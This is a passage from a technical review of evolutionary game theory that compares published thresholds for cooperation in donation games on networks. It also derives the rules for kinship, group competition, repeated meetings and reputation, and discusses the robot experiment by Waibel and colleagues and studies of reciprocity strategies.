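and it is positive only if w exceeds √N + 2. With 100 players, w must be above 12. At w = 100, where each player spends about half its time with its partner, the threshold is 4.1 (r* = 0.32).

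The calculation becomes simpler when all players have the same total strength of ties, for instance because everyone spends the same amount of time interacting. Such networks are called isothermal. Some players may divide their time among many others while some concentrate on one or two. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* shows that the condition on these networks is the one for regular networks, with k replaced by an effective degree κ̃:

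(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/κ̃ − 2), where κ̃ = N²/Σ_i(τ_i/κ_i).

Here κ_i is the effective number of neighbours of player i, and τ_i is the expected time for two ancestral lines that both start at i to meet again. On a large network, selection favours cooperation when b/c > κ̃, or equivalently when r < 1/(κ̃ − 1).

The effective degree κ̃ is a harmonic average, so players with few effective neighbours influence it most. In one network of 30 players, built by linking newcomers preferentially to well-connected players, the average number of neighbours is 5.6 but κ̃ is about 2.47, and the threshold is b/c = 2.76 (r* = 0.57). In a more extreme example, a ring of players is weakly linked to an equally large group in which everyone is a neighbour of everyone else. As the population grows, the average number of neighbours grows without limit, but κ̃ approaches 4, the harmonic mean of 2 and infinity.

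Hubs are therefore less harmful to cooperation here than Konno's formula suggests, because a hub in an isothermal network spends only a little time with each of its many neighbours. The threshold also depends on how often hubs change strategy. According to *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (2024), if all players update equally often, scale-free networks have the highest threshold of four common network types and lattices have the lowest. If players update at a rate inversely proportional to their number of neighbours, the order reverses, and the threshold can fall below ⟨k⟩.

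### Comparing two networks

It is tempting to say that the network with the lower threshold is better for cooperation. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) points out that the threshold is only part of the comparison. Allen and colleagues' formula for the fixation probability shows why:

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (δ/2N)[b(t_3 − t_1) − ct_2],

where δ is the strength of selection. The threshold is the value of b/c at which the bracket is zero, but the bracket also determines how much selection helps cooperators above that value. For 100 players it is about 1.88b − 4.78c on two joined stars and 23b − 98c on a square lattice.

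The threshold is 2.54 for the stars and 4.26 for the lattice. With c = 1 and δ = 0.01, a cooperator's chance of taking over at b = 3 is 0.01004 on the stars and 0.0086 on the lattice, compared with a neutral chance of 0.01. At b = 5, it is 0.0102 on the stars and 0.0109 on the lattice. The lattice gives the higher chance when b/c exceeds about 4.4, that is, when r is below about 0.29.

### Changing one assumption

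Several 2026 papers use coalescence times or the pair approximation to find how the threshold changes when the model goes beyond a fixed two-player game.

*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies games that depend on past behaviour. If two neighbours both cooperate, they next play a donation game with benefit b_1. After any other outcome, they play one with a smaller benefit, b_2. The cost c is the same in both games, and the table gives the critical value of b_1/c when b_1 − b_2 = c.

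| Network | One game | Changing game | r* for one game | r* for changing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two joined stars, many leaves | 2.5 | 1.92 | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| Ceiling fan, many leaves | 8 | 5.6 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| A scale-free network | 9.92 | 6.84 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On the scale-free network, a game that alternates between b_1 = 7 and b_2 = 6 favours cooperation, although neither benefit would be enough alone. Alternating helps because it weakens the dilemma. In effect, a defector who meets a cooperator gets b_2, while two cooperators get b_1 − c each. Defecting against a cooperator therefore gains only c − (b_1 − b_2), which is zero when the benefits differ by c. The combined game no longer has equal gains from switching, and the r* values in the table apply only to the better of the two games.

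If everyone is linked to everyone else, Zhang and colleagues' formula becomes (N + 1)(b_1 − b_2)/3 > b_1 + (N − 1)c. In a large population, cooperation therefore requires b_1 to exceed b_2 by more than 3c.

**Uncertain payoffs.** In the model of Yu, Sheng and Wang (2026), in *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference*, cooperators punish each defector with probability p. Punishment reduces the defector's payoff by a fraction B multiplied by the share of its neighbours who cooperate. Cooperators pay an extra cost of cpQ. Players who consider copying a neighbour weigh its uncertain payoff according to a risk attitude A, which runs from −1 (averse to risk) to 1 (drawn to it). On a star with n leaves and p of at most ½,

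(b/c)* = 12n(1 + Qp)/[(4n + 1)Bp(1 − A)],

where A is the attitude of the hub. The other players' attitudes make no difference, because a leaf has only the hub to copy and never has to compare payoffs. With many leaves, p = 0.5, B = 0.2 and costless punishment (Q = 0), the threshold is 30 for a hub that is neutral towards risk (r* = 0.034) and 15 for one that is fully averse to it (r* = 0.071). Without punishment it is infinite, so punishment alone makes cooperation possible and aversion to risk then halves the threshold.

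In a well-mixed population, the players' average attitude determines the threshold. For 100 players and the same punishment, the threshold is 141 if the players are neutral on average and 41 if all are fully averse. Without punishment, it is −99.

**Social comparison.** Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, make a player's fitness depend on its own payoff plus λ times the average payoff of its neighbours. A positive λ means that a player benefits from its neighbours' success, and a negative λ that it suffers from it. If λ is the same for everyone, the threshold becomes

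(b/c)* = [t_2 + λ(t_3 − t_1)] / [t_3 − t_1 + λ(t_4 − t_2)].

With λ = 0 and 50 players who have about four neighbours each, it is 4.57 on a random regular network, 4.60 on a small-world network and 5.12 on a scale-free one. On a large regular network without triangles, the formula reduces to (k + λ)/(1 + λ) for λ above −1, which is simply

r* = (1 + λ)/(k − 1).

With four neighbours, r* is 1/3 at λ = 0, 1/2 at λ = 0.5 and 1/6 at λ = −0.5.

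Xiong and colleagues also searched for the set of individual λ values that lowers the threshold most. On several networks the search reduced the threshold to 0. A threshold below 1 means that selection favours even acts that cost more than they give. The average λ on these networks was between 30 and 75. At such values a player's own payoff hardly counts, and Xiong and colleagues did not fit λ to data on people's behaviour.

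*Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) places each player in k groups of ℓ players. A cooperator pays c once per group and gives b to each of the other ℓ − 1 members. Death-birth updating again favours cooperation when b/c > k, but k now counts groups instead of neighbours. If each player is in four groups of three, cooperation is favoured when a cooperator gives each partner more than 4c, a total of more than 8c to each group.

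Because benefits add up, this game is equivalent to a set of two-player donation games in which a cooperator helps each of its k(ℓ − 1) neighbours at a cost of c/(ℓ − 1). With four groups of three, the cost is c/2 for each of eight neighbours. The threshold is then r* = 1/7, as on any large regular network with eight neighbours per individual. Putting b/c = 4 into the formula for r would wrongly give 1/3.

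## Why do studies of the same game report different thresholds?

With four neighbours per player, the published threshold for the donation game can be r = 1/3, 0.2 or 0.021, or there may be no threshold. The table lists these results for large populations, with the assumptions behind each.

| Update rule | Selection | Criterion | Threshold r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | Weak | A lone cooperator takes over with probability above 1/N | 1/3 |
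| Imitation | Weak | Same | 0.2 |
| Pairwise comparison or birth-death | Weak | Same | None |
| Copying in proportion to the payoff gap, averaged payoffs | Not weak | Cooperators survive | About 0.2 |
| Pairwise comparison, summed payoffs | Strong (κ = 0.1) | Cooperators survive | 0.021 |

The update rule alone cannot explain the differences, because pairwise comparison appears twice with different results. The weak-selection values hold on any large regular network, while the last two values come from simulations on a square lattice, by Doebeli and Hauert and by Hauert and Szabó. One value of 0.2 is the threshold below which a single cooperator has a better than neutral chance of taking over, and the other is the threshold below which cooperators avoid extinction.

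### Noise

Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, measured how the survival of cooperators depends on κ. They used pairwise comparison and the weak prisoner's dilemma, with R = 1, P = 0 and S just below 0, so that T was the only payoff they varied. Their three lattices all give each player four neighbours:

- The square lattice has no triangles.
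- In the second lattice, players form groups of four in which everyone is linked, and each player has one link to another group.
- The Kagome lattice consists of triangles that meet only at their corners.

On the square lattice, cooperators survived up to the highest T when the noise κ was about 0.32. The limit on T fell towards 1, where the dilemma disappears, as κ approached 0 or became very large. At a fixed T between 1 and the peak, raising the noise from zero therefore first lets cooperators survive and later eliminates them. The groups of four gave almost the same curve. On the Kagome lattice, the limit was T = 3/2 at κ = 0 and fell steadily as the noise rose.

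Although the weak dilemma has no r, these results carry over to the donation game at zero noise. Without noise, a player copies a neighbour only if the neighbour earned more, so only the order of the payoffs matters. Suppose a cooperator with i cooperating neighbours is next to a defector with j. In the weak dilemma with T between 1 and 3/2, the cooperator earns more if i exceeds j, and the defector earns more otherwise. In the donation game, the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is (i − j)(1 + r) − 4r. This gives the same order for every r between 0 and 1/3, so the two games run identically. As noise vanishes, cooperators survive at every r below 1/3 on the Kagome lattice, but on the square lattice they die out at any positive r.

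Cooperation fails on the square lattice because of ties, in which a cooperator and a neighbouring defector have the same number of cooperating neighbours. At r = 0.02, the defector wins a tie with probability 0.69 if κ = 0.1, 0.98 if κ = 0.02, and 1 if there is no noise. Triangles let cooperators spread without winning ties. Suppose three cooperators fill a triangle on the Kagome lattice, and one of them, A, also belongs to a triangle with two defectors. Each of these defectors has one cooperating neighbour and A has two, so one of them can copy A. A then has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the remaining defector has two and earns 2T. This defector can therefore copy A as long as T is below 3/2, the value at which cooperators died out in the simulations. Once it does, the second triangle is also all cooperators, and the process can repeat from its other corners.

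Szabó and colleagues conjectured that cooperation survives without noise only where overlapping triangles span the whole network. Preliminary simulations on other lattices were consistent with this. At low noise, cooperators survived on the triangular lattice but died out on the cubic and honeycomb lattices, which have no triangles. In a network made of groups of four, triangles overlap only within each group, so cooperation has no such path between groups.

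Pair approximation overestimates the survival of cooperators. For the square lattice without noise, it gives a limit of T = 2, but the true limit is 1. Calculations that track blocks of four or nine players reproduce both the limit's fall to 1 as noise approaches zero and its peak at intermediate noise.

When imitation is very noisy, payoffs hardly affect who copies whom. In this weak-selection regime, pairwise comparison never favours cooperation on a regular network.

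### The weight of a player's own payoff

The weak-selection thresholds 1/3 and 0.2 differ only because of how much weight a player gives its own fitness. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process*, made this weight a parameter, w. A randomly chosen player gives its own fitness weight w and its neighbours' fitness weight 1 − w, then keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour with probabilities proportional to the weighted values. At w = 0 this is death-birth updating. As w approaches 1, players almost never change strategy.

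Under weak selection, the generalised rule gives weight (1 − w)/(1 + w) to the comparison with players two steps away, which is worth b − kc to a cooperator, and weight 2w/(1 + w) to the comparison with direct neighbours, which is worth −kc. Together they give

b(1 − w)/(1 + w) − kc,

so in a large population selection favours cooperation when

b/c > k(1 + w)/(1 − w).

Setting w = 1/(k + 1) gives each of the k + 1 players in the comparison the same weight. This is imitation updating, and the threshold becomes k + 2. In a population of N players the condition is b/c > k(N − 2 + Nw)/(N − 2k − Nw), which gives these values for a square lattice:

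| w | Large population: b/c | Large population: r* | 36 players: b/c | 36 players: r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.333 | 4.86 | 0.259 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.2 | 7.92 | 0.144 |
| 0.4 | 9.33 | 0.12 | 14.2 | 0.076 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 0.067 | 34.75 | 0.030 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 0.029 | −314 | none |

The last entry is negative because the finite population has a tipping point at w = 1 − 2k/N, which is 7/9 for 36 players. As w rises toward this value, the required benefit grows without limit, and above it no benefit is large enough. With 400 players, the tipping point is 0.98.

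Wang and Szolnoki checked the formula by simulating lattices of 36 and 400 players. They started with about half the players cooperating and averaged the final fraction of cooperators over up to a million runs. This average rose above one half near the predicted values of b/c. At w = 0.8 with 36 players, the average fell as the benefit grew, as the negative threshold implies.

In earlier simulations with stronger selection, cooperation often became more common when players were reluctant to change strategy. Wang and Szolnoki attribute this to reluctance slowing defectors more than cooperators. Defectors invade quickly, while cooperators advance slowly because they first have to build a protective cluster. The same change to the update rule can thus make cooperation harder under weak selection and easier under strong selection.

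### Summed and averaged payoffs

On a regular network, averaging a player's payoffs instead of summing them has the same effect as adding noise. On an irregular network, it also changes which players earn more than others. In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma with summed payoffs and half the players cooperating at the start. On certain scale-free networks, cooperators became the majority for every value of T tested, up to T = 2.

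The result depends on hubs, the players with many neighbours. A cooperator with many cooperating neighbours earns far more than any of them, so they copy it and its payoff grows. A defecting hub also earns a lot at first, but as its neighbours copy it, it loses the cooperators it was exploiting and becomes easy to replace.

*Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (Ichinose and Sayama, 2014) tested how much of this advantage depends on summing payoffs and on the choice of game. The simulations began with 5,000 defectors and let players switch strategy at random with a small probability, so cooperators had to invade. In the weak dilemma, cooperation was far more common with summed payoffs than with averaged ones. The gap narrowed as the average number of neighbours rose from 4 to 16, because cooperation fell with summed payoffs and rose with averaged ones. Under averaging, cooperation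 spread mainly from players with few neighbours, since hubs had lost their advantage.

Ichinose and Sayama then switched to the donation game with c = b − 1 = r. The payoffs T = 1 + r, R = 1 and P = 0 are the same as in the weak dilemma, but S falls from 0 to −r. Cooperation collapsed under both ways of counting payoffs, except near r = 0.1.

A cooperating hub can earn much less in the donation game than in the weak dilemma. Suppose it has 100 neighbours, 20 of whom cooperate, and T = 1.5. In the weak dilemma the hub earns 20. In the donation game, where r = 0.5, it also loses 0.5 to each of the 80 defectors, so its total is −20, which is less than the 0 earned by a defector with no cooperating neighbours. Having many neighbours multiplies a hub's losses as well as its gains, so results for the weak dilemma on scale-free networks are a poor guide to how large r can be in a donation game.

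Formulas for irregular networks can even move in opposite directions. Devlin and Treloar (2018), in *A network criterion for the success of cooperation*, also used the weak dilemma and summed payoffs, and looked for the T at which half the population cooperates. They predicted that cooperators are in the majority when

T − 1 < 1 − ⟨k⟩/⟨k_nn⟩,

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of neighbours and ⟨k_nn⟩ is the average for a randomly chosen neighbour. Simulations of 10,000 players agreed well with this. On a regular network the two averages are equal and the limit is T = 1, and cooperation did nearly vanish at once on random regular networks with four, six and eight neighbours.

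Konno's condition for death-birth updating under weak selection is b/c > ⟨k_nn⟩. If ⟨k⟩ is 4 and hubs raise ⟨k_nn⟩ from 5 to 20, Devlin and Treloar's limit on T − 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while Konno's r* falls from 0.25 to 0.053. Much of this conflict comes from the different costs of cooperating in the two games. In Konno's donation game, a cooperating hub loses c for each neighbour, whereas in Devlin and Treloar's weak dilemma it loses nothing by cooperating with a defector. The studies also differ in the strength of selection and their criteria for success.

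### Survival, fixation and comparison with defection

Studies in this field use three main criteria for the success of cooperation:

- **Survival:** cooperators persist for a long time in a large population.
- **Fixation above chance:** a single cooperator takes over with probability ρ_C > 1/N.
- **Fixation more often than defection:** ρ_C > ρ_D, where ρ_D is the chance that a single defector takes over.

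Without random switching, a finite population always ends with one strategy, so coexistence is, strictly speaking, temporary. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) illustrates this on a lattice of 10,000 players with death-birth updating and T = 1.7 in the weak dilemma. The population soon became uniform when selection was weak (β = 0.01), but cooperators and defectors settled into a lasting mixture when it was ten times stronger. Fixation probabilities describe the first outcome well, but in the second, fixation can take far longer than any simulation runs.

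Reported thresholds also differ because some are for survival and others are for fixation. Cooperators persist as a small minority among defectors just below Hauert and Szabó's threshold. Under death-birth updating, a lone cooperator just below r = 1/3 is only slightly more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer, and most such cooperators still disappear.

The two fixation criteria, ρ_C > 1/N and ρ_C > ρ_D, coincide for the donation game under weak selection. Because the game has equal gains from switching, anything that raises a lone cooperator's chance of taking over lowers a lone defector's by the same amount. The criteria differ when the gains are unequal. Zhang and colleagues distinguish them in their changing game, in which mutual cooperation raises the benefit from b₂ to b₁. In a large well-mixed population, ρ_C > 1/N requires b₁ − b₂ > 3c, whereas ρ_C > ρ_D requires only b₁ −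 b₂ > 2c. If the difference is 2.5c, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector, but both probabilities are below 1/N.

Strong selection separates the criteria even in the donation game, as a ring of N players under death-birth updating shows. Let fitness be e^(δπ), where π is the summed payoff and δ the strength of selection. A block of several cooperators is e^(δ(b − 2c)) times as likely to gain a member as to lose one, except when very few defectors remain. But a lone cooperator earns −2c however large b is, and it is (1 + e^(2δc))/2 times as likely to disappear as to spread. Multiplying these ratios over every possible block size gives

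ρ_C/ρ_D = e^(δ[(N − 4)(b − 2c) − 4c]).

The sign of the exponent does not depend on δ, so cooperation takes over more often than defection when b/c > (2N − 4)/(N − 4), however strong selection is. This is also Taylor, Day and Wild's weak-selection threshold for a ring. The condition ρ_C > 1/N, by contrast, becomes harder to meet as selection grows. For 100 players, the critical values of b/c are:

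| δc | ρ_C > ρ_D | ρ_C > 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.04 (r* = 0.96) | 2.04 (r* = 0.96) |
| 1 | 2.04 (r* = 0.96) | 2.08 (r* = 0.93) |
| 2 | 2.04 (r* = 0.96) | 2.40 (r* = 0.71) |
| 3 | 2.04 (r* = 0.96) | none |

Once δc exceeds about 2.3, ρ_C cannot exceed 1/100, however large the benefit, because most lone cooperators die out before they have a cooperating neighbour. When b/c is above 2.04, lone defectors are even less likely to take over the population, so cooperation still meets the other criterion, ρ_C > ρ_D.

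*Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* (McAvoy, Rao and Hauert, 2021) distinguishes four criteria for selection favouring cooperation beyond weak selection, instead of two. One can check whether ρ_C exceeds its neutral value or whether slightly stronger selection would raise it. Likewise, one can check whether ρ_C exceeds ρ_D or whether slightly stronger selection would increase ρ_C relative to ρ_D. The paper also shows that birth-death updating, which never favours cooperation on a regular network under weak selection, can favour it in some simple populations at an intermediate strength. Selection must be weak enough for a rare cooperator to become established by chance and strong enough for its descendants to spread. The entry "none" in the opening table therefore applies only to weak selection, and a threshold could still exist at other strengths.

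### Why no single formula covers every case

A general formula would have to give the fixation probability for any network at any strength of selection. The ring is easy because the cooperators always form one block, so the size of the block describes the whole population. A well-mixed population is also easy, because the number of cooperators describes it fully. On most networks the position of every cooperator matters, and a population of 100 has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible arrangements.

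Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak (2016) gave a mathematical reason for this difficulty in *The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics*. They considered birth-death updating with arbitrary payoffs, where a player's fitness is its total payoff, or zero if the total is negative. They proved that even deciding whether a single newcomer has any chance of taking over is NP-hard. If a method could do this in a time that grew only as a power of N, every problem whose solutions are quick to check could also be solved quickly. That would prove that P = NP, which no one has proved or disproved.

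The proof turns a logical formula into a network, with a group of sites for each part of the formula. The newcomer's descendants can fill the whole network only if some assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula. Estimating the fixation probability is at least as hard as counting all such assignments. With exponential fitness, the newcomer always has some chance of taking over a connected network, but estimating that chance is still hard.

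These results rule out a simple formula that works for every game and every network, unless widely held conjectures about computation are false. Particular cases can still have formulas, as the ring does. The results also don't prove that the donation game alone is hard, because the logical construction uses a game with different payoffs, in which newcomers do well beside residents and badly beside one another.

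Weak selection avoids the problem because a calculation needs to consider only pairs of players, not whole arrangements. The computation still grows quickly with population size. According to Wang, Li and Szolnoki, the calculation for about 1,000 players exceeds the memory of a personal laptop, and the largest published calculation covers about 5,000. The same laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000. Exact results therefore tend to describe fixation in modest populations under weak selection, while simulations tend to describe survival in large populations under strong selection.

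Other measures can be easier to compute or compare. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) gives an efficient numerical method for finding when cooperators and defectors are equally common in a population whose members also change strategy for outside reasons. The method works at any strength of selection. Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, use a "cooperation index" instead of a threshold. The index combines the levels of cooperation a network supports into one number that does not depend on a particular value of c/b.

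## What thresholds do repetition, reputation, kinship and group competition set?

On a network, players keep the same neighbours, so a cooperator can receive help more often than a defector. Repeated meetings, reputation, kinship and competition between groups can have the same effect in a population without a network. Nowak gave a rule for each of them, and *Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) derives these rules by building the effect of each mechanism into the payoff table, for example by adding part of a relative's payoff to a player's own. If cooperators can resist defectors under the altered payoffs, cooperation can evolve even in a well-mixed population.

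| Mechanism | What the symbols mean | Rule for b/c | Rule for r | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | w: probability that the same two players play another round | b/c > 1/w | r < w/(1 − w) | w = 0.8: r < 4 |
| Reputation | q: probability of knowing the other player's reputation | b/c > 1/q | r < q/(1 − q) | q = 0.5: r < 1 |
| Kinship | g: relatedness | b/c > 1/g | r < g/(1 − g) | g = 0.125: r < 0.143 |
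| Group competition | m: number of groups; n: maximum group size | b/c > 1 + n/m | r < m/n | 10 groups of 20: r < 0.5 |
| Network (death-birth updating) | k: number of neighbours | b/c > k | r < 1/(k − 1) | k = 4: r < 0.333 |

Relatedness is g in the table, but Nowak writes it as r. The w in the table is unrelated to the strength of selection, which many papers also write as w.

All five rules have the form c/b < a, or equivalently r < a/(1 − a), where a is w, q, g, m/(m + n) or 1/k. This is the condition p_C − p_D > c/b again, where a is how much more likely a cooperator is than a defector to receive help. Taylor and Nowak call this assortment and regard it as the result of a mechanism, not a mechanism itself.

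Kinship and group competition, like networks, can support players who always cooperate. Repetition and reputation work only if cooperators withhold help from defectors.

### Kinship

Relatedness is the probability that two individuals share a gene through common descent, which is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping can spread if the individuals who receive the help are likely to carry it too. To represent this, Taylor and Nowak add g times the other player's payoff to a player's own, then divide by 1 + g so that the two players' total stays the same. In rescaled payoffs, the donation game becomes:

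| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | [g − r(1 − g)]/(1 + g) |
| Player defects | [1 + r(1 − g)]/(1 + g) | 0 |

Cooperating has a higher payoff than defecting in both columns if g > r(1 − g), or r < g/(1 − g). Below this threshold cooperators increase however common they are, and above it they always decline. The threshold is r = 1 between brothers and r = 1/7 between cousins. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane remarked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. At those numbers, the relatives saved, weighted by relatedness, exactly equal the one life lost.

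Biologists can rarely measure the costs and benefits of helping in living organisms, so most tests of Hamilton's rule are not quantitative. Waibel, Floreano and Keller set the costs and benefits themselves in a simulation of foraging robots (*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, 2011). Each group of eight robots searched an arena for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep a reward of c or give it up so that the other seven robots equally shared a benefit of b. A neural network with 33 connections controlled how each robot moved and whether it shared, and 33 genes set the strengths of those connections.

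Each population had 200 groups of eight robots. Robots passed on their genes in proportion to the rewards they had collected, with some mutation and recombination. Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by cloning. Eight copies of one robot gave a group with g = 1, seven copies of one robot and one of another gave g = 0.75, and eight unrelated robots gave g = 0. Mixtures of three types gave values of about 0.54 and 0.25. The researchers ran 20 populations for 500 generations at each of the 25 combinations of five relatedness levels and five values of c/b.

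The robots started with random genes and shared about half of the items they delivered. Sharing became common wherever relatedness g was greater than c/b and rare wherever it was smaller. At c/b = 0.01 (r = 0.0101), sharing was very common at every positive level of relatedness but close to zero among unrelated robots. When g was about equal to c/b, selection should be neutral. As expected under random drift, sharing then stayed near one half on average but varied much more between populations, with a standardised variance of 0.204 compared with less than 0.02 on either side of the threshold.

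Hamilton's rule predicted when sharing would evolve among the robots, even though they did not meet two assumptions often used to derive it, that selection is weak and that genes act independently. In two of the treatments, a single moderate mutation changed foraging performance by more than 25% in over 40% of the robots tested, and in nearly 60% the effect of a mutation depended on another gene.

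Two assumptions of the rule did hold in the experiment. Costs and benefits were additive, as in the donation game, and robots competed for reproduction with the whole population, not mainly with their own group. On a network with birth-death updating and weak selection, helpers compete with the relatives they help, so cooperation fails whatever the benefit. The limit g/(1 − g) therefore applies only if helping does not increase competition among relatives.

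### Competing groups

In Taylor and Nowak's model of group competition, players interact only within their group. Players reproduce one at a time, and their offspring join the same group. Players with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. When a group reaches its maximum size n, it usually loses a random member. Occasionally it splits in two instead, and a randomly chosen group dies out, so the number of groups stays at m. Defectors do better within a mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often than groups of defectors.

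For a single cooperator's strategy to take over the population, it must first take over its own group, and that group's descendants must then replace all the others. Under weak selection of strength δ, a newcomer whose payoff differs by d from everyone else's takes over a large population of N with a probability of about (1 + δdN/2)/N. This gives a probability for each stage:

- Within a large group, the cooperator earns c less than the defectors, so it takes over with probability (1 − δcn/2)/n.
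- A group of cooperators earns b − c per player and a group of defectors earns 0, so the cooperative group replaces the others with probability (1 + δ(b − c)m/2)/m.

The product of these probabilities exceeds the neutral value, 1/(mn), if m(b − c) > nc, or r < m/n. The loss within the group is weighted by n and the gain between groups by m, so cooperation does best when there are many small groups.

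Suppose b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.001 and groups hold up to 20 players. The cost of cooperating lowers cooperators' chance of taking over the first group by 1%. With 40 groups, the benefit raises the cooperative group's chance of replacing the others by 4%, so selection favours cooperation. With eight groups the increase is 0.8%, so selection opposes cooperation. The game has r = 0.5, which is below the threshold of 2 for 40 groups but above the threshold of 0.4 for eight.

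Some biologists consider group selection a form of kin selection, and in 2007 Lehmann and colleagues used the mathematics of kinship to rederive some of the group model's results. Taylor and Nowak accept that the mathematics applies but reject the conclusion that the two processes are the same. People can learn strategies from unrelated members of their group, and animals that recognise their kin can help them without living in separate groups. The disagreement does not affect the threshold in the donation game, because r < m/n is Hamilton's rule with g = m/(m + n).

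### Repeated meetings

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Taylor and Nowak derive the rule for repetition by comparing tit-for-tat with constant defection.

After each round, the game continues with probability w, so it lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 1 per round in rescaled payoffs. When tit-for-tat meets a constant defector, it loses r in the first round and then defects too. The total payoffs are:

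| | Other player uses tit-for-tat | Other player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1/(1 − w) | −r |
| Always defect | 1 + r | 0 |

In a population of tit-for-tat players, a rare defector does worse than the others if

1 + r < 1/(1 − w), or r < w/(1 − w).

The right-hand side is the expected number of rounds after the first. A defector gains an extra r in the first round and gives up a payoff of 1 in every later one, so it does better than a tit-for-tat player only if r exceeds the expected number of later rounds. At w = 0.8 the game lasts five rounds on average, four of them after the first, so tit-for-tat resists defectors when r < 4, or b/c > 1.25. At r = 4, a defector and a tit-for-tat player both earn an average of 5 against a tit-for-tat player.

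Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects once and then cooperates again gains an extra r in the round of defection. In the next round, if there is one, the player gets −r instead of 1, a loss of 1 + r. Defecting once is therefore better than cooperating throughout only if r > w(1 + r), which gives the same threshold.

The rule does not guarantee that tit-for-tat can spread in the first place. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses r to each of them and gains nothing, so defection is also stable, whatever w is. If a fraction x of a large population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, tit-for-tat earns more only when

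x > r(1 − w)/w.

At w = 0.8 this fraction is r/4. Tit-for-tat needs more than 12.5% of the population at r = 0.5, half of it at r = 2 and 97.5% at r = 3.9. Stricter criteria for success therefore have lower limits on r:

| Criterion | Tit-for-tat does better than defection when it makes up | Limit on r | At w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists rare defectors | nearly all of the population | w/(1 − w) | 4 |
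| Risk dominance | half of the population | w/[2(1 − w)] | 2 |
| One tit-for-tat player takes over more often than chance, under weak selection | a third of the population | w/[3(1 − w)] | 1.33 |

All three criteria give the same threshold for kinship, group competition and networks, because cooperators either do better than defectors at every frequency or do worse at every frequency.

### Reputation

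Reputation can replace repetition when players seldom meet twice. In Taylor and Nowak's model, cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and they know the other player's reputation with probability q. A defector among cooperators therefore receives help only with probability 1 − q and earns (1 + r)(1 − q), while the cooperators earn 1. Cooperators resist defectors if r < q/(1 − q), so r must be below 1 if players know each other's reputations half the time, and below 4 if they know them 80% of the time.

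The reputation rule is the repetition rule with q in place of w. Multiplying every payoff in the tit-for-tat table by 1 − w and then replacing w with q gives the payoffs for reputation. This rescaling does not change the thresholds, so the two stricter criteria also carry over. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, therefore count repetition and reputation as a single way of relaxing a dilemma.

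The rule assumes that reputations are accurate, so a cooperator who refuses to help a defector keeps a good reputation. If observers saw only the refusal, they might mistake the cooperator for a defector and withhold help. Nowak notes that researchers have worked out only a small part of the theory of reputation.

### Many strategies at once

The rule r < w/(1 − w) comes from comparing tit-for-tat with a single rival strategy. Among a larger set of strategies, tit-for-tat can lose to more cooperative ones, especially when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they may go on punishing each other for many rounds. In an endless game with rare mistakes, two such players cooperate only half the time on average.

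Two other strategies recover from mistakes. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and sometimes after a defection. Nowak gives the probability of cooperating after a defection as 1 − c/b, which is 1/(1 + r). Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good outcome and changes it after a bad one. Against a constant defector it cooperates every other round, so the defector averages (1 + r)/2 per round, while two win-stay, lose-shift players average 1. Even in an endless game, it therefore resists constant defectors only if r < 1, whereas tit-for-tat can resist them at any r.

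Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, calculated how often each strategy prevails when many are available. They assumed that 100 players play a donation game repeated forever, and that new strategies appear so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next arrives. With four strategies (always defect, always cooperate, tit-for-tat and its opposite) and a 1% chance of error, the whole population used always defect 61.9% of the time.

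Defection lasts longest because it is the hardest strategy to displace. Tit-for-tat gains an advantage over defectors only once two players use it, so a single tit-for-tat player takes over with probability 0.013, slightly above the 0.01 for a neutral mutant. Once tit-for-tat has taken over, a single unconditional cooperator has an immediate advantage because it does not retaliate after mistakes. When unconditional cooperators take over in turn, a single defector has an immediate advantage, and the cycle restarts.

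Players who remember both players' last moves can use win-stay, lose-shift, one of the 16 strategies available to them if they never choose at random. When c/b was low, win-stay, lose-shift was the most common of the 16, at 26.0% compared with 10.9% for constant defection. When c/b was high, constant defection had 26.6% and win-stay, lose-shift 7.8%. Constant defection became the most common strategy as c/b approached 1/2, or r = 1.

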